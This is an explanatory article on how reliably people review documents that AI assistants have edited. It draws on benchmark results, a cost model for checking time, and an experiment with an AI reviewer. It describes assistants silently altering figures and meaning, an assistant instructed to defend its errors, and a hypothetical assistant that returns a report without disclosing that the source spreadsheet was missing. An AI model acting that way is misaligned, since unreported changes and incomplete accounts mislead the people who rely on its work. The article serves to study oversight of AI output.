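# Do people reliably review documents that an AI assistant has changed?

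## What it means to review a document an assistant has changed

Office workers use AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models, to draft reports, shorten them, correct their grammar and reformat them. Sometimes an assistant also makes an alteration, which is a change to content that nobody asked it to change, such as a figure, a date or a qualifying phrase. Alterations are common enough to matter. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports that the strongest models of early 2026 damaged about a quarter of a document's content over 20 successive edits. The usual safeguard is human review, in which someone responsible for the document looks at it before it goes out. How much protection this offers depends on what the reviewer does while looking.

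Suppose a finance team writes a 40-page quarterly report containing 300 figures. The text is long-winded, so the company's controller asks an assistant only to tighten the prose. The new version is shorter and reads better. But the assistant has also changed the quarter's revenue from 41.8 million to 48.1 million without mentioning it, and the sentence containing the new figure looks normal.

### Four kinds of alteration

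The table uses invented sentences to show other ways the edit could go wrong in the same report, besides a swapped number.

| Kind of alteration | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Altered figure | Revenue was 41.8 million. | Revenue was 48.1 million. |
| Omission | Revenue includes 2.6 million from a one-off licence sale. | (The sentence is gone.) |
| Inserted claim | Sales rose late in the quarter. | Sales rose late in the quarter on strong European demand. |
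| Shifted meaning | The company may need to renew its credit line. | The company plans to renew its credit line. |

The scheme adapts one from *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022), which sorts the errors in simplified texts into insertions, deletions and substitutions. In its example of a substitution, an animal shelter's 100 cats become 200. Splitting substitutions into altered figures and shifted meanings is useful here because the two call for different checks.

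An altered figure is a number, date or unit that the assistant has replaced with a wrong one. It is hard to spot because readers usually have to compare it with something else to see that it is wrong, whereas they can recognize most misspelled words on sight. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, had 48 people proofread passages on paper. They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors but 39% of the errors of meaning, such as "moon" where the passage needed "sun". Those readers could use the rest of the sentence as a guide. That would not help if the assistant had changed revenue of 41.8 million to 48.1 million, because both figures fit the sentence equally well.

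An omission leaves nothing wrong on the page for a reviewer to see. Psychologists call the failure to notice missing information omission neglect, and Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, describe it as surprisingly hard to overcome. Laban and colleagues suggest that people might notice deletions more readily than other damage because the document shrinks, but that doesn't help the controller, who asked for a shorter text. An omission can also be only a few words long. Devaraj and colleagues cite a licence that lost the phrase "in the Modified Version" and so appeared to permit additions to the unmodified version as well.

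People may not always miss omissions more often than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI checking of clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed material containing deliberate errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

An inserted claim is easier to review in one respect, because it is visible in the text and a reader who knows the business may wonder where it came from. Software can also help flag such claims. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, an experimental text editor in which GPT-4 suggested edits and labelled whether each one added new information. When the researchers labelled 200 of these edits by hand, they agreed with the model on 97.5%. The label flags "strong European demand" as new, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

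An edit can shift a sentence's meaning by keeping the topic and most of the words but changing what the author claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. An edit that was supposed to fix only grammar made the sentence say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence contradicted itself, and a careful reader could catch that without the original. Other shifts are harder to catch because the wrong word makes as much sense as the right one. In a hospital test of AI-written chart summaries, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one summary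 called a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) "severe" where the correct word was "moderate".

### The steps of a review

A controller who says they reviewed the report may have opened the file, read it, suspected an error, checked the doubtful passage against something else, or corrected it. People can stop after any of these steps.

Suppose 100 controllers each receive the report with 48.1 in it. Ninety open the file, and 60 read the page with the revenue figure. Twelve of those 60 doubt the number, eight of the 12 look it up, and seven correct it. The eighth looks at the wrong quarter. The review rate for this group depends on what is measured. A log of opened files would give 90%, an experiment that counts corrected errors would give 7%, and a study of what people do once they have doubts would give 67%, since 8 of the 12 doubters checked.

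Published studies differ in this way, so their percentages can't be compared directly. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification, and reliance (whether the answer affects what the person decides). They also separate attempted from successful verification. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Most of the evidence therefore concerns whether people relied on an answer, and doesn't show which earlier step failed. This matters because people who never suspect an error need different help from people who suspect one but have no quick way to check.

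People sometimes suspect an error without verifying it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with an assistant that gave them false information. Some participants hesitated over a wrong answer, questioned the assistant about it and then adopted it anyway. The researchers had instructed the assistant to defend its errors, so questioning it could not expose them.

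Even a single study can yield several rates. In an InkSync experiment with 35 people, the researchers told the assistant to include factual errors in some of its suggested edits to an email. *Beyond the Chat* reports that participants kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits when they had no help with verification, and 43.5% when the editor displayed warnings and a button for checking. Even with that help, they started an average of only 2.1 verifications per session, compared with 6.2 suggested edits. When a separate audit of the finished email was added, 73% of the errors were either kept out or marked as incorrect. That figure includes errors that an auditor marked but that remained in the text.

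Correcting an error is also a separate step from finding it. Shafto printed the errors in some passages in bold italics, so readers only had to fix them, and accuracy rose from 59% to 83%. Finding the errors was the larger part of the difficulty, but readers still failed to correct about one in six of the marked errors.

### Plausibility reading and source comparison

The controller can look for the wrong revenue figure in two ways. Plausibility reading means reading only the finished document and judging whether it looks right. Source comparison means checking the document against the earlier version or the underlying records, here the team's own draft or the company's ledger.

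The figure 48.1 passes a plausibility reading because it has the right number of digits, the right unit and a believable size. Suppose revenue a year earlier was 40.2 million. True growth is then 4%, while the altered figure implies almost 20%, which would be very good for a quarter but not implausible. If a later page still gives growth as 4%, a reader can find the error by calculating growth from the revenue figures and comparing the result with that page.

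A reviewer who compares the new version with the source will catch the same figure immediately, because the draft has 41.8 and the new version has 48.1. The reviewer doesn't need to know the business or, more importantly, suspect an error. A reviewer who reads for plausibility has to doubt the figure first. Blanchard and colleagues use the term output-based skepticism for doubt that arises from features of the text, such as implausibility or inconsistency, and a good alteration has neither. They contrast this with category-based skepticism, in which people check a kind of content because they know it is risky, whatever it looks like. A rule that reviewers must compare all 300 figures would apply category-based skepticism. It is unknown whether people scrutinise figures more closely than prose of their own accord, because none of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed varied the type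 of content.

Having the source document does not guarantee a thorough comparison. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that clinicians in one study found 50.4% of omissions when they read with the source alongside, and it treats this result as an optimistic upper bound. Laban and colleagues found a similar problem with automatic checking when they had a model, GPT 5.4, rate how well edited documents preserved the meaning of the originals. Among documents of about the original length, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in a more exact, item-by-item score. Models in this role tended to give high marks to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors.

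The exact score came from programs that break each document into its parts and compare them. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score by many points, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all. For the quarterly report, the equivalent is to compare the 300 old figures with the 300 new ones. Counting the figures would reveal that one was missing, but not that 41.8 had become 48.1.

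### Measuring what gets through

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. An escaped error is one that is still in the document when somebody sends, signs or publishes it. Suppose the assistant has altered 3 of the 300 figures and the controller's detection rate is 25%, about the lower end of what the physicians managed. If the controller corrects everything found, the expected number of escaped errors is

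3 × (1 − 0.25) = 2.25.

The chance of catching every altered figure is lower than that average may suggest. If the controller has the same independent chance of catching each one, the probability of catching all three is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. A reviewer who catches 90% of altered figures would still miss at least one in 27% of such reports.

In ordinary work nobody knows what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many errors there were. A controller who spots one wrong figure may have found the only one or one of ten. Researchers therefore plant errors so that they can count the misses, but this makes the task less realistic. The InkSync researchers aimed for about half of the assistant's edits to be inaccurate, and Liu and colleagues planted 11 errors in the summary of a 700-word article. Errors are much sparser in a 40-page document with three altered figures. People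 who keep running into errors may well become warier than they would be in ordinary work, and the InkSync participants rated the assistant's accuracy only 3.2 out of 5.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behaviour, not an attitude. A controller who distrusts the assistant but still sends out its incorrect figure of 48.1 has over-relied on it.

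One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the system. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. ("Omission" here refers to the person's lapse, not to sentences dropped from a report.) The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, now addresses automation bias by requiring providers to enable the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to remain aware of it.

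An alteration that the reviewer missed is evidence of over-reliance, but it does not establish automation bias. The reviewer may have been tired or in a hurry, or may read the way most people do. Shafto's proofreaders missed 61% of the errors of meaning with no AI involved, so a study that attributes missed errors to AI needs a comparison group that worked without it.

### Edited documents and drafted documents

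In the example, the finance team still has its own draft, so software can produce a redline, a display of every difference between the two versions. The change from 41.8 to 48.1 will be somewhere in it. If the assistant had written the report from the ledger and some notes, there would be no earlier version to compare it with. The controller would have to trace each figure back to its source record, which accountants call a tie-out.

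The hospital summaries count as drafted documents. To catch the word "severe", a physician had to find the right entry in the patient's chart. Omissions are also harder to identify in a draft, because the reviewer has to decide what it should contain, whereas a redline of an edited report shows what was removed. The ten physicians who commented on the summaries made that judgment, and when they found inaccuracies, they reported missing information more often than invented content.

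An earlier version helps the reviewer less as the assistant rewrites more. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models told to make minimal edits still changed the meaning of the essays more than the students' own revisions did. If an assistant tightens 40 pages that freely, the redline may mark almost every sentence, and the change to the revenue figure will be one of hundreds.

Researchers need an original to count alterations. Laban and colleagues had models make an edit and then reverse it, for instance by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and merging them again. A perfect assistant would return the same ledger, so any difference in content comes from the model.

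## How often assistants alter documents: evidence from benchmarks

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks run on many models, to measure how much assistants damage documents. Earlier editing benchmarks mostly covered one kind of document, such as computer code or news articles. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 professional domains, from accounting ledgers to sheet music, and tested 19 models on it. No person looks at the documents at any point, so the results describe what an assistant would hand to a reviewer.

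### How DELEGATE-52 works

Researchers normally grade an edit by comparing it with a correct version, but preparing correct versions by hand for thousands of edits is expensive. In the round trips described earlier, a model makes an edit and then reverses it, so Laban and colleagues could use the original document as the correct version.

One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a real non-profit organisation. A test on it runs as follows:

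1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a fresh session, with no record of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program breaks the original ledger and the returned one into their parts and compares them.
4. The returned ledger becomes the starting point for another pair of instructions, for example to convert the amounts into euros and back.

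If the model leaves an entry out of every category file in the first step, the merged ledger won't include it. A miscopied amount will also stay wrong, because the second session has no correct copy to check it against.

In symbols, let *s* be the original document and *M* the model. The edit produces *t*, and the inverse produces a reconstruction *ŝ*:

t = M(s, edit)

ŝ = M(t, inverse)

score = sim(s, ŝ)

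The function sim gives a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two documents have the same content. The researchers wrote a separate version of it for each domain. After *k* edits (*k*/2 round trips), the score compares the latest reconstruction with the original document, so losses from earlier rounds still count. The scores below are out of 100.

The full benchmark has 310 documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A page of English prose contains roughly 700 tokens, so the documents are about three to seven pages long. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need. For the Hack Club ledger, these files included a chart of accounts and the organisation's reimbursement policy. The main experiment runs ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

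A model could earn a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To see whether this happened, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. The models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, and only part of it in about one step in six. A smaller change is easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### The scores

Three models did best.

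| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Laban and colleagues report an average loss of 25% after 20 edits in their abstract, but that figure covers only some of the 19 models. The average across all 19 was about 50%.

The first column is more relevant to someone who asks an assistant for a single edit. These models lost about 5 points on average in one round trip. IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on*, an article responding to the benchmark, gives a figure of 18% for the same stage, but that figure averages all 19 models. Two of them, GPT 5 Nano and GPT 4o, lost more than half of their score in the first round trip, while the other 17 lost about 12 points on average.

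The damage slows down as the edits continue. If GPT 5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, it would have ended at about 56 instead of 71.5. One reason is probably that most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the models did some tasks twice, and repeated tasks did less harm in a separate experiment. In that experiment, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 when it followed the same pair of instructions ten times, and at 66.9 when the tasks varied. A quarterly report that gets a different kind of edit each time is closer to the second case.

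Results for financial documents were worse than the averages suggest. Laban and colleagues report scores for individual domains in bands.

| Model | Accounting ledgers | Earnings statements | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80–90 | 55–70 | below 55 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55–70 | 55–70 | below 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 70–80 | below 55 | below 55 |

These are scores after 20 edits. All 19 models scored below 55 on spreadsheets, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus scored above 55 on earnings statements. Each domain has about six documents, so how the models rank within a column means little. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored in a higher band on ledgers than Opus, a more expensive model.

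Financial documents did badly, even though the same researchers found that models generally do less damage to text with many numbers and a repetitive structure. That pattern is weak and comes from single round trips with one model, GPT 5.2, so it gives a finance team no reason to expect its own documents to be safer than average.

### A few severe failures cause most of the damage

Individual documents' scores fell less smoothly than the averages in the first table. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip.

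| Model | Documents with a critical failure in the first round trip | By the tenth round trip | Share of all losses due to critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

About half of the documents went through 20 edits without a critical failure. With GPT 5.4, documents lost an average of 26.4 points to critical failures, but only 55.2% of documents had any, so the affected documents lost about 48 points on average (26.4 ÷ 0.552). The same calculation gives about 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

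The first column gives a rough failure rate for single edits if we assume that an edit and its inverse are equally likely to go badly wrong, and do so independently. A 6.5% failure rate per round trip then means about 3.3% per edit, since 1 − √0.935 ≈ 0.033. The same calculation gives 7.2% for GPT 5.4. These rates amount to one severe failure in every 14 to 30 edits. The assumption is a guess, because the method cannot show which half of a round trip caused the damage.

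So a reviewer who checks ten edits from one of these models may well find nothing badly wrong and conclude that the assistant is reliable, although the next edit could ruin a large part of the document. Some severe failures would be obvious. The researchers list syntax errors among the failure types, and accounting software may refuse to open a ledger with broken syntax. Other severe failures leave a file that opens normally.

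The controller's altered revenue figure would count as a smaller loss rather than a critical failure, because one wrong number among 300 would lower most scores by far less than 10 points. Stronger models have less of an advantage on these smaller losses. Subtracting the critical losses from the total leaves between 3 and 8 points of smaller losses per document for each of the 19 models. Weak models may have stayed in that range partly because they had less intact content left to damage in small ways. But Laban and colleagues conclude that stronger models are no better at avoiding small errors, and that they score higher because their critical failures come later and less often.

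### Missing content and wrong content

The weaker models mostly lost content, while the stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. To measure these two problems separately, the researchers counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after the edits. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and a score of 0.80, the missing entries account for 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 of the loss. The remaining 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 is what they call corruption, meaning content that is present but incorrect.

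By this measure, deletion caused 70–73% of the damage from GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% from Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The method probably understates deletion. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the count doesn't change, so the whole loss looks like corruption. A second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, found a smaller gap between the models. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o.

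Corruption also covers more than the altered figures that worry a controller. It includes invented content, arithmetic mistakes, duplicated entries, reordering and cases where the model skipped the inverse edit. The benchmark has no separate count of wrong numbers.

Still, the shift towards corruption weakens some simple checks. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Shanti Greene, head of data science at the AI company AnswerRocket, recommends comparing word counts for documents that aren't supposed to change. This would catch a missing page but not a changed figure, and errors that don't affect length make up a larger share of the damage from strong models.

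### Longer documents

Laban and colleagues tested how document length affects GPT 5.4's editing. They cut five kinds of document to six sizes each and gave the same instructions every time. Documents of 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 after one round trip (two edits) and 91.4 after ten, while documents of 10,000 tokens scored 90.1 and 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten.

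The early scores are noisy because there are only five documents at each size. After one round trip, for example, the 6,000-token documents scored higher than the 1,000-token ones. The trend is much clearer after 20 edits.

A 40-page report with 500 words per page is roughly 27,000 tokens, much longer than any document in this experiment. Extending the trend that far would be guesswork, but results worsened as documents got longer. Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, told IBM's writers that many models begin to struggle at around 10,000 tokens, even when they can accept far more.

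In tests, GPT 5.2 scored lower on tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging files, than on local changes to the wording. It averaged 94.0 on tasks that involved one kind of operation and 82.6 on tasks that combined five. Limiting an assistant to small, visible edits is therefore one possible safeguard, which the section on review procedures considers.

### What the 25% figure measures

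The headline figure is a drop of 25 points on a similarity scale whose weights the researchers chose. It doesn't measure the share of words changed or how often systems corrupted data, although IT Brew wrote that the best systems did so "about one-quarter of the time". For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. A recipe with an entirely wrong ingredient list but no other errors would score 60, however few words the list contained.

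The researchers tied the score to the amount of content. Removing a given share of a document's blocks had to lower the score by at least that share, so a ledger that had lost a tenth of its blocks could score no higher than 90. They also found, as the previous section described, that general-purpose similarity measures were poor substitutes. The score is a reasonable measure of damage but a poor guide to its consequences, since a wrong revenue figure and a wrong office telephone number might lower it equally.

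Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98 out of 100 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 domains, and Python code was the only domain where most models did. If a quarterly report with 300 figures were scored by the percentage that were correct, it could contain six wrong figures and still pass. That standard is too low for a document that investors rely on.

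### How far the benchmark resembles office work

In the main experiment, models ran without the software that usually surrounds them. They had to write out the whole document again for every edit, so any line could change by accident. Software that runs a model as an agent can let it alter only the relevant passage. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with a basic harness, a program that connects a model to its tools, which let the models read and write files and run Python code.

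When the models worked through a tool harness, their scores after 20 edits were an average of 6 points lower than without it. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 instead of 71.5. The researchers suggest that the exchanges with the tools gave the models more text to process, and that the tasks required too much reading and judgment for a short program to complete. The models also didn't use the tools in the safest way. GPT 5.4 edited by running code 45% of the time and by writing files out itself 49% of the time. GPT 4.1 used code alone for only 10% of its edits, and its score dropped by 9 points with the harness, compared with 3 for GPT 5.4. The disadvantage therefore seems to shrink as models make better use of code.

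The harness made a model write something before it could finish, but did not make it compare the result with the original. Commercial products may make that comparison. Microsoft's follow-up to the paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and tools built for a particular field. That is plausible, since a program can easily check that every amount in the old ledger also appears in the new one. But the follow-up gives no measurements of how much such systems help, so a buyer would have to test them.

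The headline figure also overstates the danger to an ordinary document because it comes from a chain of 20 unreviewed edits. A person who checked the ledger after each round trip could restore an earlier version before the next edit built on the damage. How much this would help depends on whether people notice such changes. Philippe Laban told IT Brew that the measurements "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

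In other respects the tests were easier than real work. The documents were short, and the instructions were precise enough to have one correct result. People at work often give vague instructions and refine them over several messages, and Laban and colleagues expect this would make the damage worse.

The benchmark's round-trip method also excludes the controller's request to tighten the prose, because that kind of edit has many acceptable results and can't be exactly reversed. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about reorganising, converting and reformatting documents than about polishing their language.

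### Newer models

The newest model in the benchmark dates from March 2026. Scores after 20 edits rose quickly in the 16 months before then, from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4. Microsoft's follow-up repeats a range of 19–34% damage for strong models. Neither it nor the original paper reports scores for later models.

Given that trend, the late-2026 models probably do better, but their scores are unknown. It would be wrong to quote 25% as their error rate. A higher average might not mean that single altered figures had become rarer, because earlier gains came mostly from fewer critical failures. A team could test its own assistant by running a round trip on a few old reports, with the same product and settings it uses in its daily work, and comparing the figures.

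### Changes of meaning in grammar edits

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, the March 2026 study with the self-driving car essays, covers the kind of request that DELEGATE-52 leaves out. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

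The researchers tested five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only the necessary corrections, fix the grammar without changing the content, complete the essay, and expand it. To measure changes in meaning, they used a program that turns each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between the embeddings before and after a revision shows how much the meaning changed.

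The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in a single direction, into a region that contained no human essays. This happened even with minimal edits, and grammar-only edits also changed the meaning significantly.

The study gives other examples besides the grammar edit that swapped the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars. In another essay, the student listed four arguments against the cars before coming out in favour of them. When asked for a general edit, GPT-5-mini replaced the list with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a third essay, it added that widespread use of the cars "presents a complex dual potential", which the student had not said. A general edit or an expansion allows a model some freedom to change content, so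 only the grammar edit clearly made a change that nobody asked for.

The grammar result may not hold for office requests, for two reasons. First, the models received the expert's comments along with the instruction, and some comments concerned claims and evidence, which conflicted with the instruction to fix only the grammar. A controller who sends a report without such comments might get a more restrained edit. Second, the models were small, cheap versions, not the strongest available.

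Embeddings also have limits, because they can reflect changes in tone and vocabulary as well as changes in what a text claims, and the distance between two essays does not translate into a number of altered sentences. The result is good evidence that telling a model to change little does not ensure that it will, but a controller could not use it to estimate how many errors to expect in a 40-page report.

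Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an assistant. Heavy use, in which the assistant generated much of the text, was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that took neither side. Heavy users also reported more often that the writing was less creative and not in their own voice, so they did notice some difference. However, participants chose how much to use the assistant, and people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

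### Whether assistants report what they changed

Reviewing would be easier if assistants accurately listed their own changes. DELEGATE-52 does not test whether they do, because it scores only the documents, not what a model writes about them.

An assistant's account could also omit an obstacle that kept it from doing the work properly, which can easily lead to wrong figures. Suppose the controller asks an assistant to update 12 numbers in the report from a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet is missing. If the assistant leaves last quarter's numbers in place and returns the report without comment, the report looks finished. The old numbers are plausible because they were correct three months ago. A redline would show no change to them, so a hurried reviewer could assume they are correct.

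Accidental alterations are harder for a model to disclose than obstacles it runs into. A missing file usually produces an error message, which the model can repeat to the user. If a model writes 48.1 instead of 41.8 while rewriting a paragraph, nothing marks the mistake. The model may then report that it tightened the prose, which is true of everything except that number. In the InkSync study, GPT-4 was good at labelling which of its suggested edits added new information, but it judged one short edit at a time. Accounting for every difference across 40 rewritten pages is a much larger task, and a redline does it without relying on the model's account.

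## How much checking is worth doing: a mathematical model

Comparing all 300 figures in a quarterly report with their sources takes time, and the controller used an assistant to save time. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant makes errors, how long they take to find, and how much trouble they cause if nobody finds them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines these quantities in a model that calculates how many minutes a reviewer should spend on a draft. The model assumes the reviewer knows these quantities and acts on them, so it describes sensible checking rather than what people actually do.

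### The best checking time

The model has five quantities:

- *q* is the probability that a draft contains an error.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error after finding it.
- *c* is the time an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it.
- *V* is the time the reviewer spends checking.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes, and c, the time it takes to sort out an escaped error, is 600 minutes.

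If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, the reviewer finds 63% of the errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in 15. In each five-minute period the reviewer finds 63% of the remaining errors, so each period turns up fewer than the last. The formula comes from search theory, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

The expected cost of a draft, leaving out the time it takes to request it, is

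V + q × (chance of finding the error × R + chance of missing it × c)

Another minute of checking costs one minute. In return, it gives the reviewer some chance of finding an error, which saves c − R minutes. Checking should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute per minute spent:

(q/κ) × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1

At the start, V is zero and the left side is q(c − R)/κ. If that is already below 1, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile. This happens when q is below a threshold:

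q† = κ/(c − R) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

Above the threshold, solving the equation for V gives the best checking time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 5 |
| 0.1% | none | 1 |

### Why a better assistant makes work faster but not cleaner

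The first three rows of the table have the same number of escaped errors, although the assistant in the first row makes ten times as many errors as the one in the third. In each case, the reviewer keeps checking until only 0.85% of drafts still contain an error, the point at which more checking isn't worthwhile. An assistant that improves from 10% to 1% therefore saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the company sends out as many errors as before. A better assistant reduces escaped errors only when its error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, where nobody checks the drafts.

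The benefit of checking also shrinks as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 10%, checking for the best length of time cuts the expected time lost per draft from 60 minutes to about 18. At 1%, it saves only about four seconds.

Similarly, in an economic model in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), users who choose a cheaper AI model with a 20% hallucination rate over a more expensive one with a 13% rate compensate by verifying more.

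A company can send out fewer errors by making them quicker to find. If a redline or a link from each figure to its source cut κ from five minutes to one, the threshold would fall to 0.17%. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer would then spend 4.1 minutes instead of 12.3 and let through 1.7 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. Lijo predicts this effect but has not tested it.

### The cost of trusting the assistant too much

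Now suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the controller believes the figure is 1%. The controller checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, finds fewer errors, and so spends less time on repairs. Total working time falls by about 12 minutes per draft.

However, 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error, ten times as many as before. At 600 minutes each, the additional errors cost an average of 45.8 minutes per draft. Subtracting the 12.3 minutes saved leaves a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If the controller underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still does some checking, the loss is

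κ(m − 1 − ln m)

The company's time records would show only the time saved, unless somebody traced the later costs back to the report. Trusting the assistant too little does less harm than trusting it too much. A controller who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses about seven minutes per draft, so it is safer to assume that the assistant makes more errors than it seems to.

### How many clean drafts it takes to drop review

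The reviewer can stop checking if the assistant's error rate is below 0.85%, but somebody has to establish that it is. One way is to audit a series of drafts completely and see whether any contain errors. If the true rate were exactly q†, the chance that *k* drafts in a row would be clean is (1 − q†)^k. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than q†, this chance must be at most 5%:

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†) ≈ 3/q†

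A threshold of 0.85% requires 352 drafts, all error-free and all of the same kind. A team that audited one draft every working day would need about 16 months, and a team that tested the assistant only on its quarterly reports would need 88 years. A new version of the assistant could have a different error rate, so the team would have to restart the count.

Even a good assistant could easily fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, low enough to skip review, it would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only 17% of the time. The calculation also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch only half, 352 apparently clean drafts show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

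### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the mathematical model in an experiment that used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of a person. Claude checked briefs that each gave nine figures: the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from July 2026 onwards, after Claude's training data ended. Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as two swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period.

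The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600. Checking all nine lines counted as 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contained an error.

In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) had a planted error. The reviewer missed no wrong figures when the instructions gave the true error rate. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, did no checking at all in 29 of the 40, and missed wrong figures in nine (22.5%). Under the time values set in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

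The reviewer calculated correctly but used a false error rate of 3%. At that rate, the expected loss from not checking is 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes, so skipping the check wasn't careless. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that revealed one. It missed the others because it didn't look up the lines that would have revealed them.

Lijo repeated the 3% condition with an added instruction to treat claims about the assistant's track record as unverified, but wrong figures still escaped review in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

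The results support the prediction that over-trust makes review faster and worse, but not the logarithmic rule for checking time. When the stated rate was true, 96% of reviews involved either no lookups or all nine, and the switch came between stated rates of 2% and 5%. Escaped errors also did not settle at a constant rate, because nine lookups found every planted error. A person reading a 40-page report may never check enough to find every error.

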